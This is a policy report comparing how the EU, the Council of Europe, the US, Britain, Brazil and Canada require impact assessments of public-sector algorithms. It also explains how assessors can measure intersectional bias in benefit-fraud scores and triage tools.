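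The second part covers the data and then the model. CNAF's two years of random checks gave it about 12,000 files for training. Random selection is an advantage because a model trained on targeted checks could learn the habits of the inspectors who chose them. But if 16% of recipients are lone-parent families, only about 1,900 of the files would concern them, and far fewer would concern disabled lone parents in any one region. The team would ask whether these numbers are large enough to measure errors. It would also discuss why it chose this type of model, what assumptions lie behind the variables and how often the model is wrong.

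In the third part, the team would describe how much freedom the inspectors have to ignore a score, whether they have the training and time to use it, and what the agency tells households about the algorithm. It would also plan how to evaluate the system once it is running.

In the fourth part, the team works through seven steps:

1. It identifies the rights affected, which here include privacy, equal treatment and social security.
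2. It checks whether specific legislation already protects them.
3. It judges how seriously the system would interfere with each right.
4. It states the aims that might justify the interference.
5. It asks whether the algorithm would actually achieve those aims. CNAF would need to show that its scores find many more overpayments than random checks do.
6. It asks whether the algorithm is necessary, or whether a less intrusive method would do. Pre-filled income declarations, for example, might prevent many of the same errors without anyone visiting a home.
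7. It weighs the benefits against the harm to people's rights.

The French dispute is largely about the last three steps, because the ombudsman objected that CNAF had not justified its heavier checks on protected groups. An agency could complete all six elements of an EU FRIA without addressing whether such checks are justified, although it might still have to defend itself in court under discrimination law.

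The FRAIA procedure does not involve sending the answers to a regulator, and a team determined to go ahead can persuade itself that the benefits outweigh the harm. Discussion among many specialists also takes more time than filling in a form. The main advantage is that a legal adviser or domain expert can challenge an answer before the team has settled on a design.

### The Council of Europe's method

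The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024. It is non-binding guidance that supports the organisation's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both public bodies and companies can use it.

Assessors begin with a context-based risk analysis of what the system is for, how it was built and where it will be used, which helps them decide how much further work it needs. They then identify the people it may affect and plan how to involve them. At this stage, assessors also consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice, a step with no equivalent in Article 27. Third, they assess each possible harm in detail by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and give people a remedy. They repeat the work as the system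 or its setting changes.

If assessors of a benefits score considered reversibility, they would see harms that a count of wrong flags does not show. An agency can refund money it recovered by mistake, but it may be unable to undo the eviction of a household that could not pay its rent as a result. HUDERIA therefore gives assessors a better way to rank harms than Article 27, which requires them only to identify specific risks. But HUDERIA is guidance and, like the FRAIA, sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

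### What practitioners already assess

Many organisations are not ready to do even the shorter EU version well. In a December 2025 report, FRA found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. FRA based the report on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. Riehle (2026) notes in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the study covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits.

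The people interviewed paid most attention to privacy and data protection, some to discrimination, and much less to other rights. In a benefits agency, these other rights would include the rights to social assistance and to an effective remedy. A check of data security and group error rates would miss the serious harm to someone who loses their income for three months while waiting for an appeal. The interview finding also supports EDRi's concern about cross-references, since an organisation that thinks mainly about data protection could easily believe that its DPIA is enough.

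Thirty-eight interviews cannot show how common these gaps are across the EU. They took place before anyone had a legal duty to carry out a FRIA, so they show how prepared organisations were, not how well they comply. But some interviewees already work with high-risk systems and will have to write the first FRIAs or supply information for them.

FRA has called for clear and consistent guidance. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights provide some in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written mainly for public authorities. The guide divides the work into five phases, draws on international human rights standards and includes a questionnaire. An agency could start using it well before December 2027, but would still have to submit its results on the official template.

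### People with several disadvantages

Better guidance may not be enough if the legal model is too narrow. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) compare the FRIA with other impact assessments and link the rights named in the AI Act to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 the Act identifies, and that the FRIA deals poorly with intersectionality and vulnerability.

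Intersectionality concerns how traits combine. Vulnerability often depends on a person's circumstances, such as poverty, illness or reliance on a single institution, and it can change over time. Article 27 mentions neither intersectionality nor vulnerability. An agency could list women, migrants and disabled people as three affected groups and describe a risk for each, yet miss the difficulty of a disabled migrant woman who cannot follow an inspector's questions and has nobody to help her appeal.

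Article 27 requires deployers to identify the categories of people likely to be affected "in the specific context", and does not limit these to single traits or to protected characteristics. A benefits agency could name lone mothers on the minimum income in rural areas as a category, and so assess gender, class and territory together. It would then have to identify the specific risks to that group. Recital 96 says deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, who may know of combinations of traits that officials would overlook.

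This reply shows that a deployer may examine combined disadvantage but does not establish a duty to do so. The recital suggests involving outsiders only "where appropriate", and a recital creates no duty of its own. Participatory methods such as PaFRIA are also optional. The 2026 regulation allows deployers to process sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions, but explicitly does not oblige them to. On the text alone, the agency with three separate lists could claim to have complied. The AI Office could make that claim harder to defend by adding a question to its template about people who belong to more than one of the groups the deployer has named.

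## Which inequalities do the rules in the Americas and Britain name?

Most rules for public bodies in the United States and Britain cover sex and race, either by name or by reference to discrimination law. Few mention class or territory. The exceptions include a duty on Scottish and Welsh public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage and a Scottish duty towards island communities. The original text of a Brazilian bill named gender, race, class and geographic origin.

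### What US federal agencies must assess

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying a "high-impact" system. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that systems that determine continued eligibility for benefits or detect benefit fraud are high-impact, even if an official makes the final decision.

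The agency must state the system's purpose and compare its expected benefits with those of the existing process. It must also describe the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when it will repeat the assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system then comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer works for the same agency, so the review is less independent than the expert review Canada recommends.

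M-25-21 does not single out women, racial minorities or any other group in these requirements. Agencies must describe any information in their data about "classes protected by Federal nondiscrimination laws" and say how they will reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. Those laws cover race and sex but generally not income or place of residence, so an agency could complete its assessment without comparing rich and poor claimants, or urban and rural ones.

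Agencies must let users and the public submit feedback "where appropriate", but they don't have to seek out the people most at risk. They publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, along with summaries of any waivers, but OMB does not require them to publish the assessments. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them.

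Under the memorandum, agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it does not follow these practices or cannot properly reduce the risks. This is stricter than Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which does not require deployers to stop after a bad FRIA. However, the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit cannot rely on it in court. It also excludes national security systems, and its risk practices do not bind the intelligence agencies.

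### What OMB removed in 2025

M-25-21 replaced a stricter OMB memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a system that affected people's rights might use other variables as proxies for a protected characteristic. Agencies also had to test whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that would "decrease equity". M-25-21 still requires testing and monitoring, but not these specific comparisons.

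OMB's 2024 rules covered class and territory through their definition of "equity", which came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The definition named women and girls, several racial groups, people in rural areas and US territories, and people affected by persistent poverty. It also explicitly covered combined disadvantage by including people who belong to more than one of these communities.

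The duty to stop using a system for decisions was narrower, applying if an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination against protected classes. The order's list of grounds for algorithmic discrimination did not include poverty or rural residence. An agency whose system disadvantaged poor rural claimants therefore had to reduce the disparity, but this rule did not require it to stop using the system. Under a more general rule, agencies were not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

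The 2024 memorandum also required agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and to ask what they thought of the safeguards. Agencies had to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative. The 2025 version keeps human review and appeals "when appropriate" but drops the duties to notify people and offer a human alternative.

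The change matters less for fraud detection than for other uses. Agencies never had to offer an alternative to AI used solely to detect fraud, or consult the people under investigation, though OMB told them to consider when to consult civil society groups or other experts. The 2024 practices applied for only about four months before OMB replaced them. OMB said it aimed to remove bureaucratic obstacles while keeping safeguards in proportion to the risk.

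OMB's 2024 list of risk factors included AI outputs with "a discriminatory effect". The 2025 list refers instead to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic", a small edit that anticipated a larger legal dispute.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Three weeks after M-25-21, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. It also directs the attorney general to start repealing such rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and to examine whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

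President Trump argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes. According to his order, an employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results has to consider race and balance the numbers by race, which is itself discriminatory, and may also abandon a useful test of skill because one group does worse on it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) adds a legal argument. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many state and local services. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The department reasons that an agency cannot use a regulation to forbid what the statute permits, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that statutes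 have a "single, best meaning". It removed the ban on disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026.

The department argues that an organisation may not know about unequal outcomes unless it investigates, so the threat of liability forces it to pay for an impact analysis and then consider race when it responds. But an algorithmic impact assessment can count how often a system wrongly flags Black and white claimants without treating anyone differently. The objection is stronger against remedies that set a separate threshold for each race. An agency can often avoid separate thresholds by correcting a faulty variable for everyone.

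In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that a difference in outcomes is unlawful only if it is unjustified. They argue that looking at effects can expose unnecessary barriers, unconscious prejudice and disguised intentional discrimination. They also say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

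The attorneys general describe the legal test more accurately than the White House, which refers to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. Employers can defend a practice that is job-related and necessary for their business. The White House's worry about deterrence is still reasonable, because a lawsuit can be expensive even if the employer wins.

Their argument about the limits of presidential power is strongest for employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Workers can still sue even if federal agencies won't help them. Title VI's ban on disparate impact, by contrast, was in the agencies' own regulations, and *Sandoval* prevents private individuals from suing to enforce those. Once an agency repeals its regulation, nobody can use it against a school district or police force whose algorithm has unequal effects, so state law matters more.

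Democratic attorneys general have also sued the federal housing department over guidance issued under the order, arguing that it threatens their ability to enforce broader state laws, according to American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance*. In a separate dispute, several states won relief from conditions the department had tried to attach to fair housing funds, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Washington victorious over HUD's attack on fair housing protections*.

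New Jersey did not join the September guidance but has its own disparate impact rules. They apply to automated hiring tools and give income thresholds and credit history as examples of neutral criteria that may have unlawful effects, according to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. An organisation may have to replace even a criterion that serves a legitimate purpose if a less discriminatory one would work. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment regulator is close to withdrawing guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination.

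The risk is that "unlawful discrimination" comes to mean only intentional discrimination. A federal agency completing an assessment under M-25-21 might then find that its system wrongly flags one racial group more often than others, and still conclude that it has no discrimination to mitigate.

### Britain's separate duties

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies in England, Scotland and Wales to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers sex, race, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, pregnancy and maternity, and gender reassignment, but not class or territory.

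A public body may go ahead despite a bad result, as long as it has properly considered the effect and does not break discrimination law. Courts can still find that it did not consider the effect properly, as the Court of Appeal did in the *Bridges* case on police facial recognition. Public bodies in England have no general duty to write an equality impact assessment, but many do so to show how they reached a decision. Scottish authorities must assess new policies and publish the results. A private member's bill in the UK Parliament, the *Public Sector Equality Duty (Repeal) Bill* (2026), would abolish the equality duty.

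The Act addresses class separately, in section 1, which requires certain bodies to consider, when making strategic decisions, how they could reduce inequalities of outcome that result from socio-economic disadvantage. This duty has applied in Scotland since April 2018 and to Welsh authorities since 31 March 2021.

The duty is not in force in England, and the Equality Act does not apply in Northern Ireland, according to Humanists UK's *Socio-economic discrimination*. In April 2026 a minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, said the government would bring the duty into force and was drafting guidance, but she gave no date, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026).

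Whether the duty applies to an algorithm depends partly on who runs it. For Scotland, the UK Parliament's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) lists bodies such as the Scottish Ministers, councils and health boards, but not the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. A claimant in Glasgow therefore has this protection when the council scores a claim but not when the UK department does. It is also unclear which choices about an algorithm count as "strategic". A decision to score every claimant probably does, but a later change to the score at which a claim is checked may not.

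An earlier government planned to repeal the socio-economic duty, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers to review public sector equality duty, repeal socio-economic duty*. Ministers later called it "ineffectual" because due regard requires no specific action and could become a "tick-box exercise", according to Parallel Parliament's *Equality Public Sector*. They also objected that the duty aims at equal outcomes instead of equal opportunities. The White House makes a similar argument against disparate impact.

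The first objection applies equally to the duty on sex and race, which those ministers left in place, so it is a reason to make both duties more specific rather than to leave class out. Research by the EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, found that Scottish and Welsh bodies widely understood the socio-economic duty but had different experiences of implementing it and wanted more training and guidance.

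Scotland also has a rare legal duty to consider territory. Under the Islands (Scotland) Act 2018, ministers, councils and other listed bodies must assess a policy, strategy or service if they think it is likely to affect an island community significantly differently from other communities. They must describe the difference and consider how to improve the outcome for islanders.

Suppose a health board plans to use an algorithm that allocates home care visits partly by travel time. The board might find no gap between men and women or between ethnic groups in an equality assessment. For an island assessment, it would consider how the algorithm affects patients who can be reached only by ferry, and whether to treat travel time differently for them. The island duty does not extend to remote mainland villages or poor urban estates, although their residents may face similar problems.

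### Brazil and Uruguay

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's bill 2338/2023 would regulate AI in Brazil. The original text required an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems and defined discrimination to include distinctions by geographic origin, race, gender and socioeconomic class. Assessors would need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and would have to be able to work independently. Their conclusions would be public, apart from trade secrets. Public bodies would have to hold a consultation and public hearing before using a high-risk system, and stop using it if they could not remove or substantially reduce the risks.

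The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024, after receiving almost 200 proposed amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). That version also bases a system's risk level on an assessment of its effects on people's lives and fundamental rights. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records that the bill went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). It was still holding seminars on 24 November 2025, and Carneiro and Fernandes summarise one of them for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

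Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in 2025 without waiting for the bill. The resolution requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, and courts must stop using any system whose discriminatory bias they cannot remove. It also bans systems that rank people by their behaviour or social situation to judge the merits of their claims or testimony. This ban directly limits the use of class, but only in the judiciary.

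Outsiders can also assess government AI. In 2020 the campaign group Transparência Brasil published a framework for doing so, with questions about discrimination, privacy and the abuse of state power. Groups can use it without permission from the agency being assessed, but may struggle to get the data they need. Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, has published a guide with questions for public bodies that use machine learning to support decisions. The guide is closer to Canada's questionnaire than to the Brazilian bill, but it is advisory and does not impose Canada's graded duties.

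### The rules compared

The Brazilian row shows the bill's original text, not law in force.

| Rule | Gender and race | Class | Territory | Consultation | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Through discrimination law | Not named | Not named | Opportunity to give feedback, where appropriate | Inventory and waiver summaries | Stop if the agency cannot properly reduce the risk |
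| Britain, public sector equality duty | Named | Not named | Not named | Varies by nation | Varies by nation | Consider the effect; a court can intervene |
| Scotland and Wales, socio-economic duty | Not named | Named | Not named | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act | Consider how to reduce the inequality |
| Scotland, island assessments | Not named | Not named | Islands only | Expected by official guidance | Assessment | Consider how to improve the outcome |
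| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 as introduced | Named | Named | Geographic origin | Consultation and public hearing | Conclusions, except trade secrets | Stop if the body cannot substantially reduce the risk |
| Canada, federal AIA | Named | Optional under GBA Plus | Optional under GBA Plus | Questionnaire asks, but no duty | Final AIA | Take measures to address the risk |
| EU, Article 27 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Optional | Summary, with exceptions for police and migration | Follow the deployer's own plan |

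### Why class and territory are often missing

Discrimination law developed largely in response to the open exclusion of people by race, sex and religion. Lawmakers could name these traits and forbid employers or officials to use them. Class is harder to define because income is a matter of degree and can change within a month. Territory is also harder to define because people move, and a boundary that matters for health care may be irrelevant to policing.

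Governments also have good reasons to treat people differently by income and place. Means-tested benefits give more to people who have less, and a flood warning should go only to the area at risk. If every such distinction needed a legal defence, ordinary administration would be much slower. Courts may also be reluctant to decide how a government should distribute money. In *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), the US Supreme Court upheld a school funding system that relied heavily on local property taxes, although poorer districts could raise far less. The Court declined to give wealth the same constitutional protection as race.

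These reasons justify permitting some distinctions, but not ignoring their effects. French law prohibits discrimination based on place of residence or economic vulnerability, while allowing justified differences in treatment. US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance. Lack of data is also often a poor excuse, since a benefits agency usually knows a claimant's income and address but may not know their race.

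An assessment that compares only sex and race can miss inequality between districts. Suppose an agency has 5,000 claimants in a poor district and 5,000 in a wealthier one, with the same mix of races and sexes in each. Its system selects 15% of claimants in the poor district for checks and 5% in the wealthier one, and within each district the rate is the same for every race and sex. Men, women and every racial group then have an overall selection rate of 10%. The assessment would show no difference, although people in the poor district are three times as likely to be checked.

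Poverty often overlaps with race or sex, so people can sometimes challenge an income rule as indirect discrimination, as under New Jersey's rules on income thresholds. But claimants must show that the rule disadvantages a protected group, so this route does not help poor people when the burden falls equally across races and sexes. Where governments stop enforcing disparate impact rules, poor people lose much of this indirect protection.

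## How is harm to people with several disadvantages found?

Assessors look for harm to people with several disadvantages by comparing outcomes for combined groups, such as migrant women, and by tracing how a system's rules, forms and staff produce the harm. They have to do both. A comparison may show that disabled migrant women lose benefits unusually often, but assessors have to trace the cause to learn why. If they find an obstacle by tracing causes, they still need counts to know how many people it affects.

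The idea behind this work comes from employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the US legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that courts treated race and sex discrimination as separate wrongs, and so overlooked Black women who were treated differently from both Black men and white women. Crenshaw called the subject intersectionality. An intersectional harm depends on a combination of traits, so an assessor who examines each trait alone may miss it.

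### The General Motors case

Crenshaw's main example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), a ruling by a federal court in Missouri. Five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when the company laid off workers by seniority during a recession.

The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. They replied that their claim was not purely about race. The court held that they could sue over race, sex or either, "but not a combination of both".

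The judge worried that recognising Black women as a class would lead to endless new classes. The number of possible combinations is a real difficulty, but these plaintiffs had raised only one, and they had the company's hiring record as evidence. White men's claims of reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, but Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected one for that reason.

Other US courts disagreed, and a federal appeals court held in *Jefferies* (1980) that employment law does protect Black women. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) notes that the US employment regulator now publishes examples of intersectional discrimination. European law is less settled. *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), from the feminist network WIDE+, presents research calling for an explicit definition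 of intersectional discrimination in European law. A 2023 EU directive already defines it, according to DIVERSIFAIR's *AI & Intersectionality* (2024), a toolkit for policymakers from an EU-funded project, but that directive is about equal pay.

Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction or several may cause an accident. A Black woman may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both together, or a kind that only Black women face. Suppose an agency checks 10% of white men, 15% of white women and 15% of Black men. If the two disadvantages add up, it will check 20% of Black women. If it checks 35%, the combination accounts for the other 15 percentage points. Black women are checked most often in both cases, but the agency would need to look for different causes.

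### Measuring combined groups

The simplest measures compare selection rates. A selection-rate difference is one group's rate minus another's, and a selection-rate ratio is one rate divided by the other. If an agency checks 30% of one group and 10% of another, the difference is 20 points and the ratio is three.

Suppose a benefits agency has 4,000 claimants, with 1,000 in each of four groups. The table shows the share of each group that the agency checks.

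| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Other claimants | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Migrants and others together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The agency checks 400 of the 2,000 women and 400 of the 2,000 men. When the same claimants are grouped by migration status, it checks 400 of the 2,000 migrants and 400 of the 2,000 non-migrants. An assessment that examined sex and migration separately would report a difference of zero and a ratio of one for each. Yet migrant women are three times as likely to be checked as non-migrant women, and non-migrant men are three times as likely to be checked as migrant men.

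A statistical model can miss this too. If an analyst enters sex and migration as separate variables, neither will appear to affect who faces a check. The analyst has to add an interaction term, which lets the effect of migration differ between women and men. Here migration raises women's rate by 20 points and lowers men's by 20. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) reports a related fault in SHAP, a popular method of explaining a model's predictions. SHAP varies each trait independently, so it can underestimate bias against people who combine several traits.

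Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied how to search for such hidden groups. They call the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that unfair results look fair. They require similar selection rates across all the groups in a family that an auditor can define from people's traits. The same test can be applied to false positive rates by including only people who do not have the predicted trait.

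Kearns and colleagues' main theoretical result is that finding a badly treated group is about as hard as finding a weak rule for predicting the system's decisions. Suppose a system checks half of all claimants. If a combination of traits predicts who is checked better than a coin toss would, people with that combination must be checked unusually often or unusually rarely. No known method finds such groups quickly in every case, but ordinary machine learning tools often do. The researchers use this search in training. One algorithm proposes a model, another finds the group it treats most unequally, and the two repeat this until they settle on a fairer model.

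Other tests suggest that the problem is common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises experiments from 2019 in which standard methods of correcting bias often equalised results for each trait separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by several traits. Mirsch and colleagues cite a comparison of eleven such methods in which improving fairness for one group could reduce it for groups the developers had not considered. An agency that corrects a gap between women and men should therefore repeat the test for combined groups.

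In a 2018 study of commercial facial analysis software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men, as DIVERSIFAIR recounts. An average for all women or all darker-skinned people would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

Assessors also have to choose how to summarise results across many groups. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* proposes comparing the two most extreme groups, at 10% and 30% in the invented example. This prevents a good average from hiding a badly treated group. But in real data the most extreme groups are often the smallest, so chance may explain part of the gap.

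*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proposes "differential fairness", which adapts a US rule of thumb on hiring to combined groups, such as migrant women. Under the hiring rule, regulators look more closely if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If 70% of migrant women and 90% of other women avoid a check, the ratio is 78%. Comparing the shares who are checked, 30% and 10%, gives a ratio of three. The difference is 20 percentage points either way, but the ratio depends on the outcome compared, so it means little unless the assessor says which outcome was used.

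The same paper offers a measure of how much bias the algorithm adds to what the data already contain, which helps separate the effect of a new system from past practice. However, an agency that used only this measure could approve a system that merely reproduced the old inequality.

### When the groups are too small

The number of possible combinations, which worried the judge, becomes a practical problem when an assessor draws up the table. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, five income bands and ten districts make 500 cells. If the agency has 5,000 cases, each cell will contain ten on average. A check rate of 20% based on ten cases has a margin of error of roughly 25 points, so the assessor could not distinguish it from a rate of zero or 40%.

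Chance would also produce many false alarms. If every cell had exactly ten people and everyone had a 20% chance of a check, about 54 of the 500 cells would have no checks, and about 60 would have a rate of 40% or more. An assessor could easily mistake these cells for favoured and mistreated groups. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, the agency would need about 246 cases in each cell, or 123,000 in total.

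A large agency may have enough data to compare selection rates across small groups, but not enough to compare how often they are wrongly flagged. The French benefits agency pays 13.8 million households, an average of 27,600 for each of 500 cells, so it could compare selection rates in detail if it recorded the relevant traits. But it has to estimate how often the score wrongly flags people from about 12,000 random checks, an average of 24 per cell.

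A discrimination claim can also fail in court because the sample is too small. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another case Crenshaw discusses, a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The appeals court would not let her represent all women because she had complained as a Black woman, so she could not rely on the wide gap between men and women at the company. Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs in the period. The court observed that promoting two Black women would have produced the expected number, and it was unwilling to find disparate impact. It limited Moore to statistics on Black women it considered qualified for the jobs, which left her with too small a sample to prove her claim.

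One remedy is to pool cases. The agency could keep two sexes and five ethnic groups but use only two income bands and divide districts into urban and rural. This leaves 40 cells with an average of 125 cases each and reduces the margin to about seven points. Five years of data would reduce it to about three, provided the system had not changed much in that time. But pooling can hide the group an assessor is looking for, such as people in a single poor district with aggressive inspectors, because their results would be averaged with those from other urban districts.

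Multilevel statistical models avoid some of this loss. They combine each small group's own results with the result expected from its members' sex, ethnicity, income and district. Suppose inspectors checked four out of ten people in a group where the expected rate was 20%. If the model gives that expectation the weight of 90 cases, it will estimate a rate of 22% rather than 40%. This protects against false alarms, but it can also hide a real harm that affects only people with that combination of characteristics, because the model treats an unusual result in a small group as probably due to chance.

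The agency can also collect qualitative evidence, such as interviews, complaints and case files. Six complaints from deaf migrants about the same telephone line can show that the line is unusable for them, even though they can't be used to calculate a rate. Such evidence matters because an assessor who reports only statistically significant gaps will tend to leave out the smallest groups. Mirsch and colleagues cite the objection that these groups often suffer the worst injustices. They also describe how some fairness measures create a perverse incentive, because adding data about a neglected group can make a model look less fair. An organisation can then get a better result by having less information, as with Canada's scoring tool.

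### Whether to collect sensitive data

More data would help with the small groups, but agencies often don't know a person's ethnicity, disability or religion. Some try to infer such traits from names or addresses. *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, a paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, calls this method largely inaccurate. Asking people directly also has problems because many decline to answer or don't fit the available categories.

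Without such data, an agency may discriminate for years without anyone being able to prove it, and officials can easily ignore groups missing from the records. Collecting the data is also risky, because a list of benefit claimants by ethnicity or disability could leak, or another department could use it for immigration enforcement. People who have suffered from state surveillance have good reason to distrust a government's promise that the data is for their protection.

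Partnership on AI argues that more data is not always the answer and can distract from a more basic harm. Its example is scores that help courts decide whether to detain someone before trial. Demographic data might show whether the scores are equally accurate for each group, but not whether a court should detain people because of what others with similar records have done. This is a good reason to decide whether a use is acceptable before collecting data to make it fairer, but a weaker reason to leave data uncollected when the agency will use the system anyway.

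EU data protection law restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. Providers had to limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. The 2026 regulation extended this permission to deployers. An agency can therefore test whether it checks disabled migrants more often, but the regulation does not require it to.

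Sex, age, income and postcode are not special categories of personal data. Ordinary data protection rules therefore usually allow agencies that hold this information to compare, for example, poor women in rural districts with other claimants.

Agencies can reduce the risks of collecting sensitive data by letting a separate statistical office hold it and return only group rates. They can also collect data from a voluntary sample instead of recording every claimant's traits, although people who fear the agency may be the least likely to take part. Mirsch and colleagues want communities to be able to refuse collection altogether. Where the risks outweigh the benefits, they propose redesigning the system so that it does not need data about vulnerable groups.

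### A work-permit tool in Canada

Even an agency with plenty of data may not combine it. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), published a GBA Plus analysis of a tool that sorts applications to International Experience Canada, a work and travel programme for people aged 18 to 35. The tool applies rules written by officers and does not use machine learning. According to IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus*, the tool puts routine cases in a Tier 1 bin, where applicants automatically pass the eligibility stage, and the rest in a Tier 2 bin for an officer to review. It cannot refuse anyone, so the main disadvantage of Tier 2 is a slower or more demanding process.

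IRCC tested the tool on 21,411 open applications from the 2023 season. Women were 52% of all applicants, 48% of Tier 1 (the faster bin) and 54% of Tier 2, and the department concludes that the gender profiles are very similar. But an applicant would want to know the chance of reaching Tier 1. According to the same table, the tool fast-tracked 3,316 of 11,119 women (29.8%) and 3,633 of 10,288 men (35.3%).

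| Season | Women fast-tracked | Men fast-tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, finalised applications | 46.8% | 45.9% |
| 2022, finalised applications | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| 2023, open applications | 29.8% | 35.3% |

The gap between men's and women's fast-track rates in 2023 was 5.5 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with so many applications. If women had been fast-tracked at the men's rate, about 610 more would have reached Tier 1. In the two earlier seasons, the gap was less than one point.

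IRCC suggests that women more often work with children or elderly people and so need more criminal record or medical checks. That may be true, but it should also have been true in 2019 and 2022, when there was almost no gap between women and men. The department treats the results from those earlier seasons as confirmation that the tool has no major effect by gender. Those results are reassuring about the rules in general, but they don't explain what happened to the women in the 2023 data. The comparison is also imperfect because the 2023 applications were still open, while the earlier ones were complete.

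Citizenship could explain the gap between women and men. None of the 2,198 South Korean applicants reached Tier 1, and 2,195 of them went to manual review, as did all 922 Taiwanese applicants. Applicants from both places need a medical examination before an officer can decide. If about 77% of these 3,120 people were women, the fast-track rate for everyone else would be 38% for both women and men, and the medical rule would explain the whole gap. If the proportion was closer to half, there would have to be another cause. The department could have settled this with a table of gender by citizenship.

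It never combines gender, age and citizenship, although it describes age as an important part of intersectional analysis. Small numbers did not prevent this, because the ten largest countries of citizenship account for 18,727 applications, an average of more than 900 for each combination of country and gender. Dividing these further into the department's six age bands would still leave an average of about 156 applications per group.

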